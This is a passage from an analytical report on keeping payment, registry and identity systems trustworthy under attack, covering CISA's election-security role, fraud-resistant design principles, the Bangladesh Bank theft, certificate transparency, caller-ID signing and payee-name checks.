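Johnson acknowledged that many state and local officials opposed the designation of election systems as critical infrastructure. Christy McCormick, a member of the federal commission that helps states run elections, called the designation's scope "vast" in *Statement by Commissioner Christy McCormick* (2017). California's election chief welcomed federal partnerships but thought the designation raised "important questions" (California Secretary of State, *Secretary Padilla Responds to DHS Designation of Election Systems as Critical Infrastructure*, 2017).

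The states did receive substantial federal help. Georgia had 30 federal threat briefings in 2020, its Republican secretary of state says in NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*. Federal staff tested states' security and ran practice exercises. The government helped pay for a centre that passes technical warnings between states, so that if hackers attack a system in Ohio, officials in Colorado and Texas can block the same suspicious activity. CISA set up a war room to exchange information with state and local officials in every federal election cycle from 2018 to 2024, according to a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

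The work also spread beyond machines and databases. CISA's *Joint Managing Mis/Disinformation Working Group Agenda* (2022) covers a June 30, 2022 meeting held under the partnership for election infrastructure. CISA's archived page *Government Services and Facilities* lists a meeting on the same date for a group "to Build Voter Confidence", apparently the same group under a later name. Within about five years, a designation that covered equipment and buildings had become a basis for work on public belief. Anyone proposing the narrow version for finance would need to expect the same pressure to expand.

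Much of the help then disappeared. In March 2025 the administration cut $10 million from two cybersecurity initiatives, one of which helped election officials, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025). The same month, DHS ended its councils with infrastructure owners. CISA has lost more than 1,000 employees, about a third of its staff, according to a ProPublica investigation in Raw Story's *Officials fear cybersecurity agency meant to protect US elections compromised by Trump* (2026). Nextgov's *Federal drawdown of election support ‘destroyed’ ongoing relationships, experts say* (2026) describes a hearing held by House Democrats at which state officials said the cutbacks had damaged trust and coordination.

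Georgia told NOTUS it had received no federal threat briefings in 2026, and four states said they now had to pay fees to the centre that shares warnings. Minnesota's secretary of state said states had found replacements for almost all the lost services. Intelligence briefings were the hardest to replace, because no private company can sell them. DHS responded that CISA's earlier budget had concealed "censorship, branding, and electioneering" and that the agency was now focusing on its legal duties. Missouri's Republican secretary of state said he was not worried about the lack of federal support.

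CISA offered a new security plan in September 2026, two months before the midterm elections. *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some officials said this was too late to help them prepare, though Arizona still planned to accept help on election day. The New York Times reported on the eve of the vote that the agency would be largely absent.

By June 2026, some election officials also saw DHS, the department that was supposed to protect them, as a possible danger, according to *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (Parks, 2026). ProPublica reports, citing two unnamed former officials, that political appointees at DHS asked CISA in 2025 to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it, and not tell the manufacturer about any flaws. CISA staff said this was impossible, and the appointees eventually dropped the idea.

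It is hard to tell whether the designation made elections safer, because the states also improved their own defences after 2016. It clearly produced practical help, but that help lasted only while the administration supported it. The designation allowed DHS to give states priority but did not oblige the department to brief or protect them.

A similar label would add little for payments in the United States, because financial services were already a designated sector in 2017. It could matter more for company registers, which are mostly run by the states. Missouri's secretary of state told NOTUS that hackers attack his office's election and business files every day, but the 2017 designation covers only the election files.

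Designation could give the people who run those registers access to federal warnings and a place to discuss weaknesses in private. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that DHS is replacing the council system it abolished and has exempted the new body from the law on open advisory meetings. The exemption may encourage frank discussion, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the council's work expands into policing speech.

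European law is a firmer model because it imposes binding security duties on businesses that issue digital certificates. Congress cannot order states to run their company registers in a particular way, but it could make federal funding conditional on similar duties. A later administration could enforce those conditions weakly, but it would need new legislation to repeal them.

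## Design principles for systems that keep working when trust is attacked

Whatever the legal status of a payment system or company register, its operators have to decide what it will do when some of the information it receives is false. Suppose a firm pays 1,000 invoices a day using a database of suppliers' bank details, and a criminal changes some of the entries. If the firm doesn't notice, it still pays 1,000 invoices a day, but some of the money goes to the criminal. If it does notice, it can stop using the database and have staff confirm bank details by phone. They may manage only 300 invoices a day, leaving a visible backlog that grows by 700 a day.

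The phone calls are an example of graceful degradation. A system degrades gracefully when it loses capacity in proportion to an attack and makes the loss visible, instead of accepting false inputs as good. The firm that pays the criminal on time has failed silently, because its payments still appear to be working normally.

Engineering definitions don't always make this contrast clear. SEBoK's *System Resilience*, an entry in a systems engineering reference work, defines graceful degradation as the ability to "transition to desirable states when damaged". One of NIST's definitions of resilience covers systems that keep their essential functions "even if in a degraded or debilitated state". A firm that promptly pays every invoice, including false ones, might seem to meet that definition. A separate NIST principle, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SA-8(24) Security and Privacy Engineering Principles*,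 rules this out by requiring that neither a failure nor the recovery from it violate security policy.

### Refusing by default, two keys and separate channels

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for secure design. One is that a system should refuse a request unless a rule permits it. A firm that follows this principle pays only accounts on an approved list, instead of paying any account that is not on a list of known fraudsters. Omissions from the approved list are easier to discover, because a supplier left off by mistake will soon complain, while a fraudster missing from the blacklist will not.

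This rule makes new suppliers wait for approval. It fails if a criminal can get onto the approved list, for example with a forged request to update a supplier's bank details. Attackers can also exploit refusals. If one anonymous report is enough to freeze a supplier's account, a rival can freeze it by sending an email.

Zero-trust architecture, which NIST described in a 2020 guide, applies refusal by default inside a company's own network. Older networks checked people at the edge and then largely trusted whatever came from inside. A zero-trust network checks the user, the device and the permission before granting access, even when the request comes from inside, and allows only what the task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder had already recommended checking every access and giving each user the fewest privileges that would do the job. These checks and limits restrict what a hacker can reach from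 one infected computer, but adopting them can mean replacing old systems that were not built for them. The network still has to trust whatever confirms people's identities. It would also have accepted the Arup employee's transfers, because the right person made them from his own account.

A two-key rule requires two people or devices to approve an action separately, as with a bank's safe-deposit boxes, so that one mistake, bribe or stolen password is not enough to authorize it. The rule takes up a second person's time and can delay payments when that person is away. It fails when the same deception reaches both people. If Arup had required a second approval, and the second employee had been on the same fake video call, both might well have approved. Hackers inside a network can also collect both passwords, and someone who approves 200 genuine payments a day may stop reading them.

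An out-of-band check, such as calling a number from the original contract, forces the attacker to control another channel. It takes time, and it works only if the channel is separate and somebody answers. AI is making it harder to tell which channels are separate. ACAMS, an association of anti-financial-crime professionals, warns of "synthetic ecosystems" in which criminals back up a fictional business with a website, customer reviews and social media profiles, all maintained by AI agents. A clerk who looks up such a company's phone number online will reach the criminals. ACAMS recommends comparing claims with government registers, credit bureaus and phone company records, because consistent false entries are much harder to create in several databases run by different organisations.

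### Limiting losses and recovering from them

Even good checks miss some forgeries, so a system should also limit the damage each one can do. If a firm caps payments to any new account at £20,000 a day and takes five days to discover a fraud, one false account can cost it at most £100,000. A holding period gives people time to notice a fraud before the money leaves. If half of the undiscovered frauds come to light each day, a two-day hold stops three-quarters of all frauds. Making payments reversible lets the firm recover money when it discovers a fraud after the hold has ended.

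This protection also burdens honest traders. A seller can't safely ship goods while the buyer can still cancel the payment, and some buyers already claim refunds on goods they have received. Attackers can get around caps by splitting payments, and can avoid extra checks on new accounts by opening accounts early and waiting. ACAMS says that some false identities build a plausible transaction history for months before criminals use them.

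**Grading confidence.** A check that answers only yes or no throws away useful information. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is false, and changed bank details are 50 times as common on false invoices as on genuine ones. For every 999 genuine invoices there is one false one, so the chance that an invoice with changed details is false is

50 / (50 + 999) ≈ 4.8%.

On a £1,000 invoice, the expected loss is £48, so a £100 check isn't worthwhile. On a £50,000 invoice, it is about £2,400, so the firm should call the supplier. The same evidence therefore justifies different actions depending on the amount. Engineers have proposed similar confidence levels for photographs and video.

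But someone has to estimate these numbers and update them as forgers adapt. It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. A correct logo and a correct address are not two independent signs that an invoice is genuine if a forger could copy both from one old invoice. If a scoring system produces too many false alarms, staff stop believing it, a problem that ACAMS reports with existing rule-based systems.

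**Detecting, revoking and recovering.** NIST's guidance on cyber resiliency aims for systems that can "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" attacks. Operators therefore have to cancel stolen keys, rebuild from a clean copy and keep records that reveal an intrusion. Saltzer and Schroeder compared such records to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can still get into, but not without leaving visible damage. They also pointed out that a clever intruder in a computer can undo the damage and erase the record, which is a good reason to keep a copy of the records on a separate machine.

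Revoking a stolen signing key can stop later forgeries, but it doesn't identify the earlier ones. Suppose a thief copies a supplier's key on March 1 and the supplier finds out on March 20. The invoices from those 19 days are a mix of real and fake ones with equally valid signatures, so customers have to confirm each by other means.

**Keeping a slower mode.** After shutting down a compromised system, a firm needs another way to work, such as a printed contact list and staff who have practised using it. This costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. The fallback also has to protect against deception about as well as the main system does, or attackers will push people onto it. Chips on payment cards are hard to copy, for example, but some card terminals accept the magnetic stripe if the chip fails. Criminals have exploited this by copying stripes onto cards with chips that don't work.

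### Veracity bonds

A system can make lies expensive instead of catching them. UNSW BusinessThink's *From deepfakes to digital trust* describes one such proposal, called "veracity bonds", from researchers at the University of New South Wales and the accounting firm PwC.

1. A person who publishes a claim deposits money as a bond.
2. Anyone who thinks the claim is false can challenge it by giving evidence and depositing the same amount.
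3. A jury of verified users decides who is right.
4. The loser's deposit goes to the winner and the jurors.

A bond that people forfeit for lying is a signal of the kind Michael Spence described. It costs honest people little because they expect to get their money back, while liars expect to lose it. But the bond has to be large enough to deter lying. If a liar gains *G* from a lie and loses a bond *B* with probability *p*, lying still pays whenever *G* > *p* × *B*.

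Lucas Barbosa, who led the research, says that veracity bonds could probably have prevented the Arup fraud, because the impostors could not have provided the collateral. But the fraud was worth about $25.6 million, so if the criminals had expected a 50% chance of losing the bond, it would have had to exceed $51 million to make the fraud unprofitable. Arup's real finance chief would have had to deposit as much to order a genuine transfer of $25.6 million. A smaller bond might have stopped criminals with no money, but not a gang with the proceeds of an earlier fraud. Barbosa adds that genuine managers could have proved who they were with bonded digital identities. Digital identities probably would have stopped the fraud even without bonds.

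The researchers calculate that if 10% of potential jurors are malicious, a jury of 43 reduces the chance of successful collusion to below 0.00004%. This result depends heavily on the 10% assumption. If 40% were malicious, they would hold a majority on about 9% of randomly chosen juries of that size. A larger jury also doesn't protect against a fake that convinces honest jurors.

Bonds favour people with money, especially because the proposal gives claims with larger bonds more visibility. Sam Kirshner, another of the researchers, says they don't yet know how consumers will respond or what size of stake would affect trust. Bonds seem better suited to public claims, which a jury has time to examine, than to urgent payments.

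### The arithmetic of redundancy

All of these safeguards sometimes fail, which is the usual argument for combining several. Suppose a firm uses three checks that each miss 10% of forgeries. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three checks at once, perhaps because every check consults the same corrupted database, and that the checks are independent for the other 95%. The share that gets through is

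0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%.

Out of 10,000 forgeries, about 510 now succeed instead of 10. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards because they share a weakness. Adding a fourth check with the same weakness only reduces the number to about 501. Changing one of the existing three to use a separate source helps much more. If that check catches 90% of the forgeries that fool the other two, about 60 succeed.

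A firm that tests its checks one at a time can't tell whether they fail on the same forgeries. Three checks that each miss 10% of forgeries might together miss almost none, or the full 10% if they always fail on the same ones. The firm has to test all the checks on the same forgeries and identify what they share, such as a database, a software supplier, an AI model or a tired employee.

### Reaching agreement when some participants lie

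Participants can also check one another, but some may be dishonest and tell different people different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a problem for an army. A commander sends an order to attack or retreat to several lieutenants, who can exchange messages about what they heard. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All the loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order.

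With three generals, a single traitor can make this impossible. Suppose lieutenant Anna receives an order to attack, but lieutenant Boris tells her that the commander ordered him to retreat. Either Boris is lying or the commander sent them different orders, and Anna can't tell which. She has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and did order Boris to retreat, Boris has to obey for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

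Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what order they received, and each follows the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants, all loyal, compare the same three reports and reach the same decision. In general, tolerating *f* liars takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants, so tolerating ten takes at least 31. Some shared financial ledgers use similar methods to keep their copies consistent.

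Unforgeable signatures relax this requirement. Boris can no longer invent an order from the commander, and a commander who signs two conflicting orders reveals himself as a traitor. Lamport and colleagues showed that the loyal generals can then agree no matter how many traitors there are. This result assumes that generals can detect a missing message. On networks where messages may arrive arbitrarily late, systems generally need 3*f* + 1 participants even with signatures.

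Neither result helps when every honest participant has read the same false source, because both are about whether participants agree, not whether they are right. Suppose 100 banks exchange signed reports of an interest rate, and all of them got the rate from one data provider that a hacker had compromised. No bank is lying and every signature is valid, so the banks agree on the wrong rate. Adding another 100 banks that use the same provider would not help. A second provider with its own sources might reveal that something was wrong.

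### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016 hackers tried to steal $951 million that Bangladesh's central bank held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), and took $81 million. The US Department of Justice blamed North Korean hackers in a 2018 criminal complaint. Much of what is known about the banks' responses comes from a Reuters investigation by Das and Spicer. The New York Fed declined to answer their questions, so their account relies partly on unnamed sources and on Bangladeshi officials, who had reason to blame the Fed.

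The theft tested at least eight layers of protection.

1. *Network security* failed. In early 2015 the hackers sent Bangladesh Bank's staff job applications with links to malware, and at least three computers tried to download it. A police forensics expert said the bank had no firewall and used second-hand $10 switches to connect computers to SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment instructions. The bank should have walled off its SWIFT room from the rest of its network, according to Fortune (2016).

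2. *Authentication* worked but did not help. The hackers used an employee's credentials to send orders from the bank's own system. The messages really did come from Bangladesh Bank, although nobody there had approved them.

3. *The format check* held once. On Thursday, February 4, the New York Fed rejected all 35 orders because they did not name the intermediary banks. The hackers fixed the mistake and sent 35 more.

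4. *Monitoring for unusual payments* failed. The New York Fed automatically paid five of the new orders, worth $101 million. Four were to individuals, whereas none of Bangladesh Bank's 285 instructions over the eight months to January had been, according to a source close to the bank. The Fed usually looked for unusual patterns the day after a payment request.

5. *Sanctions screening* succeeded by luck. The address of a Philippine bank branch contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. The match prompted Fed staff to look more closely, and they did not pay the other 30 orders. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the case called this a "total fluke".

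6. *Asking the customer* failed. The Fed sent its questions over SWIFT, but the hackers had sabotaged Bangladesh Bank's system and disabled the printer that recorded its messages. It was also the weekend in Bangladesh. Staff assumed that the printer had an ordinary fault and did not manage to print the messages until Saturday afternoon.

7. *Emergency contact* failed. Bangladesh Bank found an email address, a fax number and phone numbers on the Fed's website. American Banker's *The $81M International Cyberheist* says it sent three emails and a fax between 2:31 and 7:03 on Saturday morning, New York time. The Fed monitored these contacts only on weekdays.

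8. *Checks by other banks* stopped one payment, with some luck. The hackers had misspelled "foundation" as "fandation" in a $20 million transfer to a Sri Lankan non-profit. Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, asked Bangladesh Bank about it, and Bangladesh Bank stopped it, according to Fortune. The Department of Justice says instead that the recipient bank stopped the money. The other $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines that someone had opened under false names nine months earlier.

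Luck therefore protected about $870 million, or 91% of what the hackers requested. Even the match on "Jupiter" was inconsistent, because four of the five paid orders also contained the word. A source close to Bangladesh Bank told Fortune that the Fed could not explain why it paid five orders and stopped 30 when some of the same false names appeared in both groups. A lucky spelling mistake like this one is less likely today, since an AI writing tool would have corrected it.

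Fairly simple changes would probably have prevented Bangladesh Bank's loss. The Fed could have held any payment to an individual the bank had never paid before until someone at the bank confirmed it by phone. A one-day hold might also have been enough, because by Friday Fed staff were already questioning four of the five payments and could have kept the money while they waited for an answer. The Fed has since set up a 24-hour hotline for about 250 account holders, mostly central banks.

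Before the theft, the New York Fed was already worried about weakness at the customers' end. Former officials said it had recently focused on loose controls over access to SWIFT at foreign central banks, according to Reuters' *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks*. Bangladesh has so far recovered only about $15 million of the stolen money, and $66.4 million is still missing, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026). On November 25, 2026, the court postponed the deadline for the police report on the theft for the hundredth time.

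### The costs of friction

Stricter checks stop more forgeries but also delay more legitimate business. Suppose a firm uses three independent checks, each of which misses 10% of forgeries and wrongly rejects 2% of genuine invoices. The firm's overall error rates depend on how many of the checks an invoice has to pass.

| Rule for paying an invoice | Forgeries paid | Genuine invoices held up |
|---|---|---|
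| It must pass all three checks | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| It must pass at least two | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| It must pass at least one | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

If the firm receives a million invoices and 1% are false, requiring each one to pass all three checks instead of two stops 270 more forgeries but delays about 57,000 more genuine invoices. At £50,000 per forgery, the stricter rule saves £13.5 million. It is worthwhile only if each extra delay costs less than about £240.

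A delay costs many suppliers less than that. At an annual interest rate of 8%, waiting two more days for £50,000 costs about £22. But a small supplier that needs the money for Friday's wages could lose far more, and the firm that imposes the delay doesn't bear that cost.

Other safeguards exclude people. Approved lists favour existing suppliers, and bonds shut out people who can't afford the deposit. One participant in an ACAMS discussion said that identity documents are becoming "essentially useless" as evidence. If banks respond by relying more on credit records and phone histories, migrants and young people who have neither may find it harder to open an account, although criminals can build up both over time.

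Friction also encourages workarounds. Employees share passwords when the second approver is away, or split a £30,000 purchase in two to stay below a limit. Saltzer and Schroeder made ease of use one of their eight principles because protection works only if people apply it routinely and correctly. ACAMS warns that simply adding verification steps inconveniences legitimate customers while sophisticated attackers find a way around them. It advises banks to treat confirmation through a second channel as normal, which is easier if they don't ask for it too often. Suppliers rarely change banks, so a clerk can phone to confirm every change of account details, but a clerk who had to phone about every invoice would probably start ticking the box without making the call.

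## What earlier efforts to secure trust achieved

Web browsers, telephone networks and banks have used several of these principles for years. The results are mixed, and attackers have often moved to something the new check did not cover.

### False website certificates and public logs

Browsers check a website's certificate before showing the site as secure, and any certificate authority (CA) on the browser's trust list can issue a certificate for any address. In 2011 a small Dutch CA called DigiNotar could therefore issue a certificate for google.com, although Google had never asked it for one.

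Hackers broke into DigiNotar in June 2011 and issued themselves 531 false certificates for 344 domain names, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Someone then used a false Google certificate to spy on people in Iran.

1. When a user tried to reach Gmail, the attacker's computer intercepted the connection and presented the false certificate.
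2. The browser found a valid signature from a CA on its trust list and showed the page as secure.
3. The attacker's computer relayed everything between the user and the real Gmail, and could read messages and passwords on the way.

Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, put the number of people affected at about 300,000, almost all of them in Iran.

DigiNotar revoked some of the false certificates but kept the breach secret. It became public in late August, after someone in Iran saw a browser warning while logging in to Gmail and asked about it on a forum, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). Google's Chrome browser had a built-in list of the certificate authorities that could vouch for Google's own sites, but most other websites had no such protection. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticised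 DigiNotar for not reporting the attack immediately.

Nobody could identify all the false certificates, so browser makers blocked every certificate DigiNotar had issued, including those on Dutch government websites, and the company went bankrupt.

Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which makes CAs publish what they issue.

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends its contents to several public logs.
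2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to publish the entry soon, typically within 24 hours.
3. The CA attaches the receipts to the certificate.
4. The browser shows a warning page instead of the website if the certificate lacks enough receipts from logs it recognises.
5. Website owners, or firms they hire, search the logs for certificates they did not request and ask the CA to revoke them.

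A log has to be hard to rewrite, or a hacker could delete the evidence. Its software hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash is left. Changing any old entry would change that final hash. Because each round halves the number of hashes, proving that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries takes only about 30 hashes (2^30 is roughly a billion).

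The logs don't stop a hacked CA from issuing a false certificate, and an attacker can use it until somebody notices. But the attacker must now either leave public evidence or have the certificate rejected by browsers. Google's *Certificate Transparency* adds that the logs let outsiders check whether a CA follows its own stated practices.

DigiNotar's false certificates went unreported for about two months. In September 2015, by contrast, Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs within days. Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, had issued it in an unauthorised test. Investigators found many more problems at Symantec, and by late 2018 Chrome no longer trusted its old certificates.

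The logs only help if somebody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare monitors the logs but missed these entries for about 18 months. The danger was limited because only one major software maker, Microsoft, trusted that CA by default in its products. These cases suggest that the logs speed up detection, but nobody has a good count of the attacks they have prevented.

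Coverage is nearly complete. Chrome began requiring the receipts in 2018, and all major browsers now require them, according to Transparency.dev's *CT in Firefox*. CAs that make mistakes find out quickly. agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* describes a week in which 16 CAs mishandled a routine change of logs and issued certificates that some or all mainstream browsers rejected. Chrome's engineers also monitor the logs. Logs must be available 99% of the time, and the engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours, according to Acer (2025) in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*.

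Changing the trust list on people's own computers is one way around the logs. Chrome requires logging only for certificates that trace back to a CA on its default list (DeBlasio, 2026, *Change to Chrome's CT policy*). In 2019 Kazakhstan's government told citizens to install a certificate that would let it read their encrypted traffic, and browser makers had to block that certificate specifically.

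Ordinary criminals have an easier method, which is to register an address that looks like a bank's and get a genuine certificate for it, often free and within minutes. The browser correctly confirms that the visitor has reached that address, but it cannot detect that the visitor meant to reach the bank's site.

### Company names in the browser

Extended validation (EV) certificates, introduced in 2007, were meant to solve this problem. To get an ordinary certificate, an applicant only has to show that it controls a web address. For an EV certificate, the certificate authority also checks that the company legally exists and that the applicant is authorized to act for it. Browsers displayed the company's name next to the address, often in green, so that customers would notice if the name was missing on a fake site.

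An EV certificate could mislead users even when the company name on it was correct. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained an EV certificate for it, at a total cost of about $177. Some browsers then showed his site under the same name as the well-known payments company, which is registered in a different state. The CA had made no mistake, because company names are not unique.

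The larger problem was that few people seemed to use the company name. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, ran a large field experiment that hid the name from some Chrome users and showed it to others. If people relied on the name, hiding it should have made some of them hesitate before logging in or entering card details. On most measures, the two groups behaved the same.

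The experiment removed names from genuine sites but did not expose anyone to fake ones, so it cannot rule out that the display protected some people. Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info*, which explains Google's decision to move the name, acknowledges that no single study is conclusive but says that the research as a whole points to the same conclusion. Chrome and Firefox both announced in August 2019 that they would move the name out of the address bar, so users now have to click to find it.

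Incomplete coverage also made the display less useful. Suppose one site in 1,000 is fake and 10% of genuine sites show a company name. About 900 of the 1,000 sites then show no name, and one of those is fake, so a missing name raises the chance that a site is fake only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 900. A missing name would be a much better warning to customers of a bank whose real site always showed one, but they would have to remember that it did.

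Criminals who ran fake sites had little reason to change their methods, because a site without an EV certificate loaded normally. Security keys, small devices that people plug in to log in, counter the same attack without relying on the user to notice it. The key's response works only for the address where the user registered it, so a lookalike site gets nothing it can use. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring the keys in early 2017.

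### Signed caller identity

Phone networks let callers choose the number that appears on the recipient's screen. This has legitimate uses, such as showing a company's main number, but it also lets a fraudster appear to call from a bank. Since June 2021, American rules have required large phone companies to sign calls under the STIR/SHAKEN standards, and smaller ones have since had to do the same.

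1. The caller's phone company attests to what it knows about the call. Level A means it knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. Level B means it knows only the customer, and level C means it knows only where the call entered its network.
2. It signs this statement with a digital certificate and sends it along with the call.
3. The recipient's phone company checks the signature. It may label the call, or use the result to help decide whether to block it.

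The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, also values the signatures because they help investigators trace calls. A signature shows which company vouched for the call, so investigators know where to start asking, but even a level A signature doesn't show that the caller is honest.

Most calls still seem to arrive unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* reports that about 42% of calls arrived with signatures (30.1% at level A, 3.3% at level B and 8.3% at level C). TransNexus sells call-authentication software and collects these figures from its customers, so they may not represent the whole network. Signing is much more common between the biggest companies. TNS (2025), another supplier, found that 84% of traffic between seven large American providers was signed and verified in the first half of 2025.

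The main gap is technical. Internet-based networks carry a call's signature, but older equipment drops it, so a signed call can arrive without its signature. TransNexus suspects that some companies route calls over older equipment so that nobody can trace the calls back to them.

Signing seems to have pushed unwanted calls away from the largest companies. Those companies were the source of 2% of unwanted automated calls in the first half of 2023, down from 8% a year earlier, according to TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap*. The callers turned to smaller companies with older networks. Some also use SIM boxes, which hold many SIM cards and make calls look as if they come from ordinary mobile phones. TNS is now less confident that a level A call is legitimate.

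The effect on fraud is less clear. The call-blocking company YouMail estimated that Americans received about 50 billion automated calls in 2021 and 53 billion in 2024, many of them lawful. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half over the same period, but reported losses from frauds that began with a phone call rose from about $700 million to about $950 million. Better blocking and legal action may explain some of the fall in complaints, and some people may have given up complaining. None of these figures isolates the effect of signing, but they provide no evidence that it greatly reduced fraud.

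TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) shows that the number of signed automated calls had mostly levelled off. The FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026) proposes to address several weaknesses in STIR/SHAKEN with stricter attestation standards and tougher rules on what a phone company must know about the companies that pass calls to it.

### Checking the payee's name

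Banks used to route transfers by account number and ignore the name the customer typed, so they would pay a criminal who had changed the number on a supplier's invoice. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes the payee-name check now used in the euro area. When a customer enters a transfer, their bank asks the payee's bank whether the name matches the account. The customer sees the result, which is "match", "close match", "no match" or "verification not possible", and then decides whether to pay. For a close match, the customer also sees the real account name before deciding.

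In 2017 the Netherlands introduced a check that the payee's name matches the account. SurePay, which provides it, says fraud involving domestic transfers fell by 81%, but the company sells the service abroad and has an interest in a high figure. Dutch criminals increasingly phoned people and posed as their bank's fraud department. Losses from this trick rose from about €27 million in 2020 to about €48 million in 2021. A caller who has already won the victim's trust can explain away a warning about the name, for example by saying that the bank has opened a new "safe" account.

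Britain's largest banking groups began introducing the name check in 2020, and more firms joined in 2023 and 2024. UK Finance separates scams that redirect a payment meant for someone else from scams in which the payee is correctly named but dishonest. A name check can catch only redirection scams. Losses to these fell from at least £210 million in 2020, more than half of all losses, to about £139 million in 2025, just under a quarter. Over the same period, losses to dishonest payees, through fake investments, online sales, romances and advance fees, more than doubled to £437 million.

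This is what one would expect if the check worked and criminals adapted. But banks also added other warnings over these years, and the check was already in use for part of 2020, so the figures do not measure its effect precisely.

Since October 9, 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer Verification of Payee, which checks whether the payee's name matches the account. In Luxembourg, 60% of early checks gave a match, 19% a close match, 14% no match and 7% no answer, according to the national banking association ABBL's *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg*. The 14% figure is worrying because customers may learn to ignore the warnings. If 20 transfers in a million were fraudulent and every one of them produced "no match", they would be among 140,000 such warnings, or one in 7,000. The no-match rate should fall as companies correct the names in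 their payment records.

These figures measure how often names match, not whether the check has reduced fraud. The latest Europe-wide fraud figures predate the check. According to ECB (2025), payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. The European Banking Authority, which produced the report with the ECB, says customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers. Under the new rules, a bank must refund a misdirected payment if the bank failed to run the check, but a customer who ignores a correct warning generally bears the loss.

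### Making banks refund victims

Britain has gone further by requiring payment firms to refund most people tricked into making a domestic transfer. It was still the only country with such a rule in June 2026, according to Reuters (Seers). Under the rule, which took effect in October 2024:

1. The victim reports the scam to their own bank, which normally has five business days to refund them. It can keep back up to £100 and does not have to pay more than £85,000.
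2. The bank that received the stolen money pays half of the refund.
3. A bank can refuse if the customer was too careless, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves.

The second step changed banks' incentives the most. The receiving bank opened the criminal's account and may be able to spot and close it, but it usually paid nothing before. Suppose vetting accounts more carefully costs that bank £300 for every £1,000 of fraud it prevents. Before the change, the bank would have spent £300 and saved nothing, but it now saves £500.

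The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which made the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate it. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compared scams on Britain's main fast-payment system in the rule's first year with those in 2023. The value stolen was about 21% lower, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million transferred fell from £181 to £116.

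Every firm came under the rule at once, so there was no control group. Frontier Economics' best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the firms with the highest fraud rates improved the most. The five firms that had received the most stolen money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. However, unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway, so part of this difference may be chance. Interviews with the firms provide some support. One payment firm said it introduced fraud controls, including holds on risky payments, mainly because of its new liability, and that its losses were about half what it had forecast.

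UK Finance reported that losses from authorised payment scams rose by 19% in 2025, which seems to contradict this. But UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the payment happens. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them, so many of the claims closed in 2025 were for payments made before the rule. To compare the two periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only scams reported within six months, which leaves out many investment scams.

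Newer figures suggest that some of the early improvement may have faded. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses from authorised payment scams rose 22% on a year earlier to £316 million in the first half of 2026, while cases rose 25%. Late reporting probably does not explain all of this. Purchase scams, which people usually discover fairly quickly when the goods don't arrive, cost victims £66 million in those six months, compared with £118 million in the whole of 2025.

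Some of the fraud also moved to payments the rule does not cover. Personal losses to scams that send money abroad rose from about £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the rule took effect.

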